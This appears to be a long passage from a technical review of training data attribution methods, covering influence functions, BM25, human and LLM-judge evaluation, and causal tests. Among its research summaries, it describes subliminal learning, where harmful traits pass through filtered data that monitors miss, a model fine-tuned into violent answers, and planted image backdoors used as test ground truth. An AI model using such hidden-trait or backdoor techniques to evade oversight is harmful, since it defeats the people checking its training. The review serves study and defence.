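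The study also shows that a method can score much better when it has only a short list of candidates to search. With about 300 distractors per query, Chang and colleagues' version of TRAK had an MRR of 0.401, close to the original result. When it searched all 19.6 million sentences, of which an average of 2.5 stated each fact, its MRR fell to 0.001. Its tail-patch score was negative, so training on its top choices made the correct answer slightly less likely. Chang and colleagues blame this mainly on the type of gradient TRAK uses and its lack of normalisation. TRAK's success in the retraining test therefore doesn't show that it would work in a search of this size.

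A tail-patch takes much less compute than retraining, but it measures what the model would learn from a passage now, not what it learned from that passage during training. If the model learned a fact thoroughly from one passage, another step on that passage may add almost nothing. The measure also favours gradient methods over BM25, because a gradient score estimates roughly the effect of one more training step.

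BM25 isn't the best tool for finding support either. Chen, Kang and colleagues (*FASTTRACK*, 2024) point out that it doesn't distinguish passages that support a claim from passages that are merely relevant. For a claim about the monthly reach of a company called Alloy Digital, BM25's first result supported the claim, the second contradicted it and the third was unrelated. FASTTRACK groups the training data into clusters, labels each cluster with keywords and retrieves the clusters that match the query. It then uses a language model to check whether each passage in those clusters supports the claim.

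Chen and colleagues compared the methods by F1, which combines the share of retrieved passages that are correct with the share of correct passages that are retrieved. On 10,000 examples from Akyürek and colleagues' benchmark, FASTTRACK reached an F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.40 for BM25 and 0.02 for TracIn. On a set that included contradictory versions of the same Wikipedia statements, FASTTRACK reached 0.91 and BM25 reached 0.55. But FASTTRACK never uses the model whose claim it is tracing, so it finds passages that support the claim without measuring how much they influenced the model.

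### Training without the fact

Sindlinger and colleagues first removed every sentence they could find with a certain property, rather than the examples that a method ranked highest, and checked that this changed the model. They then tested whether influence functions could find those sentences.

The property was either a fact or one of four grammatical constructions. For each property, Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on the whole corpus and another without the sentences that had the property. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The models were small, GPT-2-style models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

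They then ranked the training sentences by how much more each one influenced a correct sentence than an incorrect one. For example, "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ only in the pronoun, so most of the unrelated influence should cancel, as it did for "Lima" and "Cusco".

For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the same construction. For certain questions, and for words like "anymore" that normally need a negative, the share was at most 51%. For reflexives such as "himself", the share was 30%. BM25 found reflexives every time, because the two test sentences differ in that word.

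Facts were harder to find. At most 35% of the top ten examples named both parts of the fact for a model trained on openly licensed text, and at most 26% did for a model trained on Wikipedia. BM25 did worse than the best influence method here. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so when BM25 compares them, it gives similar scores to all sentences that mention France.

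It was also hard to remove a fact. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that named both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. If one of the two was relatively rare, they also removed the sentences that named it alone. Yet accuracy on facts with reasonable support in the corpus fell by only 3.7 points for one model, from 18.8%, and by 3.2 points for the other, from 20.5%. Only 52 facts in one corpus and 261 in the other were learned with the sentences and not without them. Models even did better on some facts. After the sentences about Warsaw were removed, for instance, a model could correctly choose Prague as the Czech capital because Warsaw was no longer a competing answer.

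For the Wikipedia model, one of the three influence methods returned top-ten lists in which 19% of the sentences mentioned both parts of the fact and 66% mentioned only one. About 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to normalisation, which favours very short texts. A reader would probably reject most of these lists.

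But the sentences that name only one part may not be mistakes. They are far more common than sentences that name both, and they may teach the model that Paris is a likely answer to questions about capitals. For the rarer names, Sindlinger and colleagues removed both kinds of sentence together, so we can't tell from the retraining which kind taught the fact. The 26% score counts every sentence with only one part as a miss, which may be too strict.

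Readers can make the same error with grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the highly ranked sentences that lacked the construction were still related to it. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but its pronoun agrees with "boy" in the same way, so it could help a model choose "himself". Someone checking only for reflexives would reject it. But the researchers identified these links by linguistic analysis and did not retrain the models without the related sentences.

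### Indirect evidence for grammar

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* does include that kind of retraining, for 15 grammatical phenomena in five small models, each trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each phenomenon, the researchers ranked the training sentences by their influence on the model's preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences. They set aside the direct examples and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained the model from the same starting point, with the data in the same order, and tested it on new sentence pairs.

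As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and with similarly common words. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for every phenomenon in every model, by an additional 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences chosen for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on other phenomena by only 0.3.

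The largest losses mostly came from phenomena the models had never learned well. On one of these, the original models were right 31% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The median is therefore a better guide than the largest loss.

Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 did less damage than removing the influential ones, so shared words do not explain the result. The influential sentences had only 1.15 to 1.33 times as much word overlap with the test sentences as random sentences did, but they met at least part of the phenomenon's structural definition at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. A linguist who knew what to look for might see the connection, while a reader matching words or topics would probably miss it.

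Five phenomena had enough direct examples to remove 60,000 of those as well, and this also did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. This doesn't show that direct examples teach less, because the researchers drew them at random from a larger pool, leaving other direct examples in the corpus, but chose the indirect sentences for their high influence. The experiment also tested whole groups, so it doesn't show that any particular sentence mattered.

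### What readers saw in large models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply influence functions to large language models and read the results. Sindlinger and colleagues report that the top passages often seemed to match the query in surface features rather than meaning, though larger models produced more abstract matches. The filter described earlier may have caused part of the surface similarity, because it selected candidate passages by shared words.

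Grosse and colleagues also found that a passage's influence fell almost to zero if it gave the key phrases in the opposite order from the query. A reader would say that "The first president of the United States was George Washington" and "George Washington was the first president of the United States" state the same fact, but only the one in the query's order would have much measured influence.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) studied models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. A reader shown only the top five would therefore see no supporting document in at least 45% of cases. For questions that required reasoning, Ruis and colleagues found that the influential documents rarely contained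 the answer. Many instead showed how to solve similar problems, for example with a formula or a piece of code.

In these studies, researchers read the results for relatively few queries. Chang and colleagues note that both studies searched only a small part of the training data, and so may not have scored the most influential documents.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues argue in *Concept Influence* (2026) that attributing a single output favors training examples that resemble it on the surface. They fine-tuned a model on a mixture of ordinary and harmful opinions, then asked it how to get revenge. Its violent answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. To see what the influential training examples had in common, they grouped them by topic using features from another language model. When they used ordinary influence functions, the top groups included legal terms, tax relief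 and food.

Kowal and colleagues' alternative replaces the loss on the answer with the strength of a chosen concept inside the model. They represent the concept, here "evil", as a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in the model's internal activations $a_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, and score each training example $z_i$ by

$$\nabla_\theta\big(\mathbf{v}\cdot a_\ell(z_q;\theta)\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta).$$

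This is the influence formula with a different first factor. It estimates how much an example affected the concept rather than every word of the answer. For the revenge question, the top groups were now about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and most of their influence came from the harmful half of the data.

These groups look much more relevant, and a retraining test partly supports them. On four fine-tuning datasets, Kowal and colleagues removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had a language model rate how evil the answers were. Removing the examples ranked highest by Concept Influence reduced the rating most. Removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions also reduced it substantially, although a reader would probably have dismissed that method's results after seeing topics like tax relief and food. Those topics may partly reflect the rest of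 the answer, such as its remarks about the law.

A much simpler method, which skips gradients and ranks training examples by how strongly they activate the "evil" direction, also did well on some data. On a real collection of conversations, training on only the 5% that this method ranked safest produced a model that followed instructions as well as one trained on all the data, with an evil rating of 0.8 rather than 2.3. But the method sometimes failed completely on a dataset of arithmetic problems with mistakes in them, which can also make a model behave badly elsewhere, because a wrong sum does not resemble an evil answer even in the model's own features.

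### When attribution methods disagree

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, found that methods that return relevant panels often rank the training data quite differently. They fine-tuned seven language models on each of five datasets and compared 12 methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, outside text embeddings or shared words.

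Methods of the same type tended to organise the documents in similar ways, but agreement between types was low. The rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training documents another method would rank higher, a test on which guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same type. Between types, it passed 65% only for embedding methods paired with methods based on shared words.

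They then read some of the results. For each pair of four methods, they took one document where the two methods agreed most and one where the two agreed least, and compared each document's five nearest neighbours under both methods. In a dataset of reading-comprehension questions and another for fact tracing, the neighbours often shared a question type or a broad category of meaning. In mathematics and code, the neighbours tended to share a way of setting out the problem.

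Methods whose overall rankings differ can still return examples of the same general kind, at least on some tasks. A reader could therefore find both sets of examples plausible even if they had none in common. The evidence for this is limited, because Schoenegger and Roth read only 60 pairs of neighbour lists, chosen from the extremes, and did not count how often methods that disagreed returned the same category. They also didn't retrain any models to test which ranking was more faithful.

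Three quite different methods often placed refusals of unsafe requests close to statements about when the model's knowledge ends. A reader who compared only their topics would see no connection, but both kinds of example teach the model when not to give a normal answer, which may be why the methods grouped them.

### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which, unlike the earlier ones, even a careful reader appears to have no connection to find between the training data and the output. Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists to remove anything that might refer to the trait, then fine-tuned a second model on them. The second model also developed a preference for owls. Other traits, including a tendency to give harmful answers, transferred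 in the same way, and traits also transferred through code and written reasoning. Language models asked to look for signs of the trait in the data did not detect it reliably.

The effect mainly requires that the two models, called the teacher and the student, start from the same or closely matched parameters. It generally disappeared when the student came from a different base model than the teacher. Cloud and colleagues prove a result that explains why the starting point matters.

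Let both models start at parameters $\theta_0$. Suppose the teacher acquires its trait through a small training step $\varepsilon\Delta$, where $\Delta=-\nabla L_{\text{trait}}(\theta_0)$ is the direction that lowers the loss on examples of the trait fastest. Now give both models some unrelated input $x$. If $J_x$ is the matrix that records how each parameter affects the output on $x$, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $\varepsilon J_x\Delta$. Train the student for one step, with learning rate $\eta$, to reduce the squared difference. Its parameters move by about

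$$\delta=\eta\,\varepsilon\,J_x^{\top}J_x\Delta,$$

and the resulting change in the student's loss on the trait is about

$$\nabla L_{\text{trait}}(\theta_0)\cdot\delta=-\eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert J_x\Delta\rVert^2\le 0.$$

To this approximation, imitating the teacher on any input, even one unrelated to owls, either strengthens the trait in the student or leaves it unchanged. If the student starts from different parameters, $J_x$ differs between the two models and the argument fails. Real students also learn from the particular numbers the teacher writes rather than from its full output, so a single list may weaken the trait even if thousands of lists together pass it on.

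The last formula is a product of gradients, much like TracIn's. Gradient methods could therefore, in principle, detect examples that carry a trait, while BM25 and ordinary text embeddings have nothing to match. But each example may contribute only a little, and the highest-scoring ones would still look like ordinary lists of numbers, so a reader could not tell a correct panel from a random one.

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced the effect to particular tokens in the data. They compared what teachers with different traits would write and found the rare points where the teachers' tokens would differ. Leaving these tokens out of the student's training loss removed most of the transfer. Someone who has only the training data cannot make this comparison.

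## The limits of human readers: bias, sample size and reading time

No reader could tell that a list of numbers can pass on a preference for owls to a model trained on it. People also struggle with ordinary panels of top-ranked examples, because they rarely know the training set well, may see what they expect to see, and can read only a tiny part of the data.

### The case against the "eye test"

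Hammoudeh and Lowd object to the common practice of printing a test example next to the training examples that a method ranked as most similar or dissimilar to it. They call this an "eye test" and give four reasons for considering it unscientific.

The limits of human readers start with the lack of a ground truth, meaning an independent record of which examples belong on the panel. Most published panels have none. There are exceptions, such as the text messages in which Nematov and colleagues planted labelling rules, but the evidence then comes from the planted rule, and a program could do the counting instead of a person.

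Most readers also don't know the dataset well enough to tell whether the examples shown are especially representative. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of airplanes, and someone looking at five of them has usually not seen the rest.

Hammoudeh and Lowd add that many training examples may be much more similar to the query than the ones the method returned. Suppose 400 of the airplanes resemble the query as closely as the five on the panel do. Any five of the 400 would then make a panel that looks excellent. This argument assumes that a good method returns the most similar examples, which isn't true of a method that estimates influence. It still reveals a weakness in the eye test, because a reader who judges by resemblance can't tell whether the panel shows the closest matches. A control panel from a similarity baseline helps, since it shows some of the closer matches.

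Their last reason is that people who judge by eye are prone to confirmation and expectancy bias, so they tend to find what they already believe or hope to find. The three works they cite for this are about peer review, the examination of skeletal remains and forensic science, not training data.

Hammoudeh and Lowd conclude that researchers should evaluate attribution methods with quantifiable experiments and verify the results against a ground truth. That standard is right for claims that one method is more faithful than another, but it is too strict for debugging, because a reader can spot swapped labels or garbled text without knowing which examples a perfect method would rank highest. Their examples of judging methods by looking at the top-ranked examples include Koh and Liang, who also compared their scores with retraining.

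### Do readers see what they expect?

No published experiment appears to have measured this bias on attribution panels, so for now the evidence comes from other kinds of explanation. In an easily designed experiment, a researcher could show two groups the same panels, tell one group that they come from a promising new method and the other that they come from a random draw, and compare the ratings.

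*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) tested explanations that mark how important each word was to a model's output. People's ratings of this importance also depended on irrelevant features of the text, even though the explanations displayed the importance explicitly. They rated short words as less important, and gave higher ratings in short sentences and where the sentiment was intense. Bar charts and corrected colours reduced several of these biases. Similar distortions seem likely with panels of training examples, because a photograph or a page of text has many more irrelevant details than a single word, but their size is unknown.

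There is some evidence that readers are receptive to panels of training examples. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) reports interviews with machine learning practitioners from several high-risk fields. Developers and end users had different priorities, but overall they liked the idea of learning about a model through its training data. The interviews recorded their attitudes but did not test their judgement.

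### A user study with nearest training examples

The most relevant experiment with example-based explanations is by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*. They showed 320 lay users images, each with the label a ResNet-34 classifier gave it and the classifier's confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some users saw nothing else, while others also saw either an attribution map (a heatmap of the pixels that mattered for the label) or the three nearest training images.

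The nearest images always came from the class the classifier had predicted. Nguyen and colleagues measured the distance between images using features from the classifier's last convolutional layer. One group of users worked on ImageNet and another on Stanford Dogs, which has 120 dog categories. For each dataset, the researchers used 150 photographs the classifier had labelled correctly, 150 it had labelled wrongly and 150 adversarial images, which they had altered slightly to make the classifier fail.

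| What users saw besides the image, label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on Stanford Dogs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, users shown the nearest images did best, and their lead over users shown GradCAM or the main-object heatmap was statistically significant. In a follow-up with 11 machine learning researchers, those shown nearest images averaged 76.7% and those shown GradCAM averaged 68.0%.

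On the dog images, showing users the nearest images made them significantly less accurate than showing them no explanation. The adversarial images caused this drop. On unaltered dog photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs in practice, users with nearest images were right 82.9% of the time, which was better than any other group and slightly better than a rule that accepted every label above a confidence threshold.

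Nguyen and colleagues found that on the adversarial dog images, both kinds of explanation tended to make users agree with the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier calls a Bernese mountain dog a Gordon setter, the three nearest setter images look much like the dog in the picture, and a lay user takes them as confirmation. Wrongly labelled images made up two-thirds of the test set, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group scored on the dogs.

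This acceptance bias is the closest existing measurement of the problem with panels. It suggests that examples from the predicted class can make a wrong label look right when two classes look alike. But someone checking an attribution is answering a different question, so the effect may differ in size.

The ImageNet result is not evidence that example-based attribution is faithful, because examples can help with a task without having influenced the model. Nguyen and colleagues chose the images by resemblance and did not measure whether they had influenced the classifier. Three field-guide photographs of a lorikeet that the classifier had never seen would help a user tell a lorikeet from a bee-eater just as well as the three training photographs, although they could not have caused the classifier's answer. A faithful panel might also be less helpful, since the dog images that helped Koh and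 Liang's network recognise a fish would not help a person do so.

A better way to test understanding is to have people infer something about the model and compare their answers with a known truth. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) did this in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, with 240 participants and synthetic images whose attributes the researchers could control. Participants had to identify which attributes the model relied on. Those who only compared various images with the model's predictions did better than those who saw concept-based explanations, and about as well as those who saw counterfactual images. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent study in which readers must pick out the training examples that really changed the model.

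### How many panels, and how many hours?

Even an unbiased reader can check only a small number of panels. Suppose a method fails on a fraction $p$ of all queries. The chance that 20 randomly drawn queries all give plausible panels is then

$$(1-p)^{20}.$$

This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.14. So if a reader finds all 20 panels plausible, then at 95% confidence the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, or one query in seven.

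Comparing two methods takes many more queries. Suppose one method gives plausible panels for 50% of queries and the other for 60%. A researcher needs about 390 queries per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same queries for both methods can reduce this number. If the two methods get the same verdict on 80% of the queries, about 155 are enough.

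The table shows how long this takes if every panel has ten examples and each example takes one minute to read.

| Goal | Queries | Examples to read | Reading time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Show that one method fails on fewer than 14% of queries | 20 | 200 | 3.3 hours |
| Show that it fails on fewer than 5% | 59 | 590 | 10 hours |
| Show that it fails on fewer than 1% | 299 | 2,990 | 50 hours |
| Tell a 50% success rate from 60% | 390 per method | 7,800 | 130 hours |
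| Compare two methods on 1,000 queries | 1,000 per method | 20,000 | 333 hours |

The first three rows assume that the reader finds no failures. After even one failure, the reader has to read more panels to support the same claim. The times are also for one reader, and checking whether the judgements are consistent requires a second, which doubles them.

One minute is reasonable for a photograph or a short passage. A web page of 2,000 words takes eight minutes at 250 words a minute, which would raise the 333 hours to about 2,700. Skimming would take less time but favours documents that share obvious words with the query.

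Reading more panels also doesn't solve the main problem, which is that plausible attributions may not be faithful. Suppose a team reads panels for 1,000 queries and finds 92% of them plausible, with a margin of error of under two percentage points. The estimate of plausibility is precise, but it is hardly evidence of faithfulness, since BM25 might also have scored 92%.

### What the top of the ranking leaves out

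A reader who checks the top ten examples from an index of 5 million sees 0.0002% of it. Two studies from 2026 suggest that these ten often do not summarise the rest of the ranking well.

The first, by Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, tests different ways of choosing a few examples from a ranking. They ask how well the gradients of the chosen examples can reproduce the gradient of the query. With $g_q$ for the query's gradient and $g_i$ for those of the $k$ chosen examples, their selection relevance score is

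$$\xi=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_q\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert g_q-\sum_{i=1}^{k} t_i\,g_i\big\rVert^2},\qquad t_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i t_i=1.$$

The weights $t_i$ are fitted separately for each query. The score is $10\log_{10}\xi$, in decibels. At 0 dB, the chosen examples are no better than guessing zero for the whole gradient, and below 0 dB they are worse. Each drop of 10 dB means ten times the squared error.

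Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three small language models, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, on a collection of instructions and answers. They then ranked 86,600 of the training examples for each of 1,000 queries, using BM25 and two gradient methods, DataInf and LESS. These are their scores for ten chosen examples.

| How the ten examples were chosen | Gradient methods | BM25 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Largest scores, ignoring sign | −22.9 and −22.3 dB | +22.2 dB |
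| Random | −2.6 dB | −2.6 dB |
| Scores closest to zero | −0.1 dB for both | −1.0 dB |

With the gradient methods, choosing the most helpful, most harmful or most influential examples worked about equally badly, and far worse than choosing at random. This may be partly because the top-ranked examples were redundant, since in one worked example their prompts were nearly identical. When Schoenegger and Roth picked a more varied set from the top 100, the scores improved by a few decibels but stayed well below those for random choice.

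The most influential examples may still be relevant despite these results. Because the weights must add up to 1, the fitted gradient is an average of the chosen ones. If those are much larger than the query's gradient, the average is usually too large as well, and the error becomes very large. Examples with small gradients produce an average close to zero, which scores about 0 dB whatever the examples contain. The score therefore probably penalises the high-loss examples that influence functions tend to rank first, and the good result for the least influential examples may be weak evidence of their value as explanations. Schoenegger and Roth instead argue that the least influential examples suit an explanation that supports the model's answer, because removing them is least likely to change that answer.

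Schoenegger and Roth also trained each model for one more step on the chosen examples and checked whether the original answer became more likely than after a step on random ones. Above 0 dB, the selection relevance score predicted this effect fairly well, with a correlation of 0.58, but across the full range the correlation was only 0.09. Low-scoring selections had effects centred on zero, so they did not reliably make the answer more likely than random examples did. Schoenegger and Roth stress that relevance is not faithfulness, and that they can't tell whether inaccurate influence estimates caused the low scores. The study is a good reason not to assume that the top ten examples are the best ten to show a reader, though it doesn't show which ten would be best.

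The second study is narrower and concerns where language models learn to say how confident they are. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) had 11 open models answer questions and then state the probability that their answer was correct. For each response, they used BM25 to find ten training examples similar to the question and answer, and ten similar to the request for a probability. They ran both searches separately on the models' original training data and the later fine-tuning data. They then scored each example's influence on the stated confidence with a variant of TracIn, which compares gradients.

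For the model OLMo2-13B, the conclusion depended on how they summarised the scores:

- The single most influential example was usually one about confidence. In more than half of the cases it came from the confidence examples in the original training data.
- The average score over ten examples was higher for those about the question and answer.
- When they compared every example of one kind with every example of the other, those about the question and answer won only about 44% of the time.

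Someone who read only the top example would conclude that the model had learned to sound confident from text about confidence, but someone who averaged ten scores would conclude the opposite. Xia and colleagues warn that "relying solely on the most influential examples can be misleading", and they prefer the comparison of all pairs because a few extreme scores can't dominate it. That comparison still covers only examples that BM25 had already selected, and the researchers did no retraining to find out which summary was right.

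### Using language models as judges

If people can't read enough panels, a language model can grade the examples for relevance instead. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to compare the paper's own influence method, also called LoRIF, with LoGRA, an earlier method that takes more storage for the same level of detail. Claude rated the top-ranked example from each method for 1,000 random queries on each of two models, using a scale from 1 (completely irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical or directly corresponding).

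| Judge's verdict | OLMo-3-7B | Apertus-70B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average rating of LoRIF's examples | 3.04 | 2.91 |
| Average rating of LoGRA's examples | 2.49 | 2.24 |
| Queries where LoRIF's example was better | 35.1% | 40.8% |
| Queries where LoGRA's example was better | 8.0% | 9.1% |
| Queries where the two tied | 56.9% | 50.1% |

A person would have needed 67 hours to read these 4,000 examples at one minute each. The researchers also could not choose flattering queries, because the queries were random. Li and colleagues present the ratings as evidence that the examples are useful for inspection, and they report separate tests of the effects on the model. This is a sensible way to use a judge, because a rating of 3.04 alone would show only that LoRIF's top examples tend to be more relevant than LoGRA's.

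LLM judges also make mistakes. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four open language models with human assessors on passages from web searches. On a scale from 0 to 3, the models graded 45% to 67% of the passages higher than the humans did, and only 5% to 12% lower. Their confidence was almost as high when they were wrong as when they were right.

When the models had to choose the better of two passages, swapping their order reversed the choice for 24% to 45% of pairs. When the choice stayed the same, it was right at least 85% of the time. A researcher comparing two panels should therefore run the judge in both orders and count a reversal as a tie.

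Inflated grades matter little if they affect both methods equally, but some of the errors would favour particular attribution methods. Yu and colleagues took passages that both humans and models had judged irrelevant and added one sentence to the start of each. When that sentence was just the text of the query, one model gave most of the passages the top grade, though two others were fairly resistant. When it answered the query in different words, the passages usually got only a 1 or a 2. A judge with this weakness would overrate BM25 and underrate a method that finds documents with the same content in other words. The judges also gave passages lower grades when they were shortened without changing their meaning, which could hurt methods whose normalisation favours short texts.

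These models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger judges may do better. Before trusting any judge, a researcher can grade a random sample of examples by hand and compare those grades with the judge's, separately for each attribution method. The researcher can also include a few irrelevant passages stuffed with words from the query to test whether the judge rates them as relevant.

Even errors that favour neither method make the difference between them harder to detect. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of the relevant panels but also 40% of the irrelevant ones. Two methods with true success rates of 50% and 60% would then appear to succeed 67.5% and 73% of the time. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 5.5, and detecting it takes about 1,080 queries per method instead of 390. A sample that large is feasible for software and solves this problem, but it does not correct a preference for shared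 words, and judgements of relevance still do not measure influence.

### Categories and group summaries

Another approach is to read a sample by hand, note the kinds of example that recur, and write rules or train a classifier to count them in every panel. For a factual query, the categories might be passages that state the fact, passages that name only one part of it, passages with the same sentence pattern, and fragments. Sindlinger and colleagues' counts of sentences naming one or both parts of a fact work this way.

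Sorting the top examples into categories and counting them gives more information than giving each example a single mark for relevance. If 20% of the top examples state the fact and 60% mention only one part of it, a researcher can remove each group in a separate retraining test. Without those tests, labeling the 60% "partial matches" or "errors" reflects only the reader's opinion of which examples should have taught the model the fact.

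The hand-read sample also limits what the program can find. A kind of example that makes up 1% of the panels has a 13% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 200. Some kinds have no visible feature to write a rule for, as with the numbers that passed on a preference for owls. It helps to keep a category for examples that fit no other category and occasionally read a fresh sample from it.

A researcher can also add up or average the scores by cluster or by source, such as a website, a book collection or a stage of training. This uses the whole ranking instead of the top ten, so thousands of moderately influential examples can together outweigh a single outlier. The totals need correcting for the size of each group. Forum posts that supply 40% of the top-ranked examples are not overrepresented if they also make up 40% of the training data, but they are overrepresented fourfold if they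 make up 10%.

Adding up individual scores can misstate a group's influence, because the effects of its members may overlap. A cluster's name can also mislead. A person or program chooses a label such as "tax relief" after reading a few of the cluster's members, but what the model learned from them may have nothing to do with tax. Grouping by source has the advantage of not depending on anyone's judgement of content. A developer can leave out a whole website, retrain the model and see whether the output changes.

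## Tests that measure cause instead of resemblance

Retraining without a website's data tests cause directly, but it takes at least one full training run and usually several. Tests that need less compute can rule out bad attributions first. Some need only the finished model and take minutes, while others require training a model on data with a planted answer. Retraining tests need the most compute because they involve training from a handful of models to several hundred. The quanda software library implements many of these tests.

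### Does the ranking depend on the model?

The model randomisation test computes the ranking for a query twice, once with the trained model and once with the same network given random weights. The random network has learned nothing from the training data. If the two rankings are nearly the same, they can't reflect what the trained model learned.

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) borrowed this test from work on heatmaps and applied it to 14 ways of scoring training examples, on six small datasets of images, text and tables. Distances between raw inputs failed with a rank correlation of 1, because they don't use the model. Some measures based on the network's internal activations also failed, with correlations above 0.7 on two of the datasets. Influence functions, RelatIF and the other gradient measures passed.

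The test detects when an untrained network would have produced the same panel of examples. A reader can't tell this by eye and could mistake the panel for evidence about the trained model. Passing the test proves little, since a program that used the weights only to seed a random shuffle would also pass. A method that fails can still find influential examples. Singla and colleagues' baseline ranks images without using the classifier, yet removing its top-ranked images often changed the classifier's answer. But such a ranking can't explain why two models trained on the same data behave differently.

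### Same class, same subclass

Hanawa and colleagues also designed two tests that replace the reader's judgement of relevance with a count. The identical class test measures how often the top-ranked training example has the class that the model predicted. In the harder identical subclass test, the researcher randomly merges the original classes into two groups, A and B, and trains the model only to tell the groups apart. If the query is a cat and cats belong to group A, the top-ranked example should be another cat, not a truck that is also in group A.

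*Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) notes that a random ranking would pass either test $1/C$ of the time when there are $C$ equally common classes. These are some of Hanawa and colleagues' average success rates.

| Measure | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---:|---:|
| Distance between raw inputs | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| RelatIF | 0.779 | 0.659 |
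| Cosine between gradients | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Influence functions did worse than raw distances, which ignore the model. Hanawa and colleagues trace this to the few training examples with very large gradients, the same outliers that RelatIF removes. The near-perfect class score of the gradient cosine is partly built in. For a linear classifier, the cosine between the gradients of two examples is

$$\cos(g,g')=\cos(r,r')\,\cos(x,x'),$$

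where $x$ is the input and $r$ is the error, meaning the predicted probabilities minus the correct label. The first factor can't be negative when the two examples have the same label, but it can be when the labels differ. So the measure favours examples of the same class, whether or not they mattered most.

Hanawa and colleagues offer the two class tests as minimum requirements for plausibility. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) argue that such tests can mislead people looking for influential examples. The most influential example may support the prediction by contrast. Koh and Liang's helpful dog, for example, would fail the identical class test.

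K and Søgaard also object to the related test that a training example should rank first when used as its own query. A typical example may be redundant, while removing an unusual one near the boundary between classes may change the answer a lot. The self-query check from the inspection steps is still good for finding shuffled indices, but a single failure doesn't necessarily indicate a mistake.

The class tests therefore work best for detecting problems. A success rate close to $1/C$ means that something is probably wrong, or that a few outliers dominate the rankings. But if one method scores 0.78 and another scores 0.99, the difference doesn't show which is more faithful.

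### Planting the answer

A researcher can change the training data so that the source of a behaviour is known, then check whether the attribution finds it. This provides the ground truth that ordinary panels of top-ranked examples lack.

Wrong labels are the easiest thing to plant, but ranking examples by loss alone would also find many of them. K and Søgaard prefer a backdoor. They added a small mark to 100 training images of the digit 0 and relabelled those images as 1. A network that learns the backdoor will classify any marked 0 as a 1, and it can only have learned this from the marked images. They trained 20 networks and averaged each method's scores over them. Every method gave the marked training images higher scores than the clean ones. In a similar test with the handwritten letters A and B, only TracIn and the gradient cosine found the marked images.

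The marked training images also resemble the marked queries, so a similarity search might pass this test too. A test for image generators has the same problem. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023), Wang, Efros and colleagues tune an existing model on a chosen exemplar, such as an object or artistic style, and then generate new pictures with the tuned model. The exemplar must have influenced these pictures, so a good method should pick it out from a large collection of other images. But the exemplar often looks like the pictures, and tuning gives it far more influence than one image would have among millions.

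Invented facts make it easier to tell whether a training document taught the model a fact or only resembles the test question. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model on made-up knowledge. One task taught it new functions that always return the same value, and the other taught it rules for sorting objects into queues. The model could not have learned these facts anywhere else, and the test questions were worded unlike any of the training documents. For a fact taught by $N$ documents, an attribution method's score was the share of those documents that it ranked in the top $N$.

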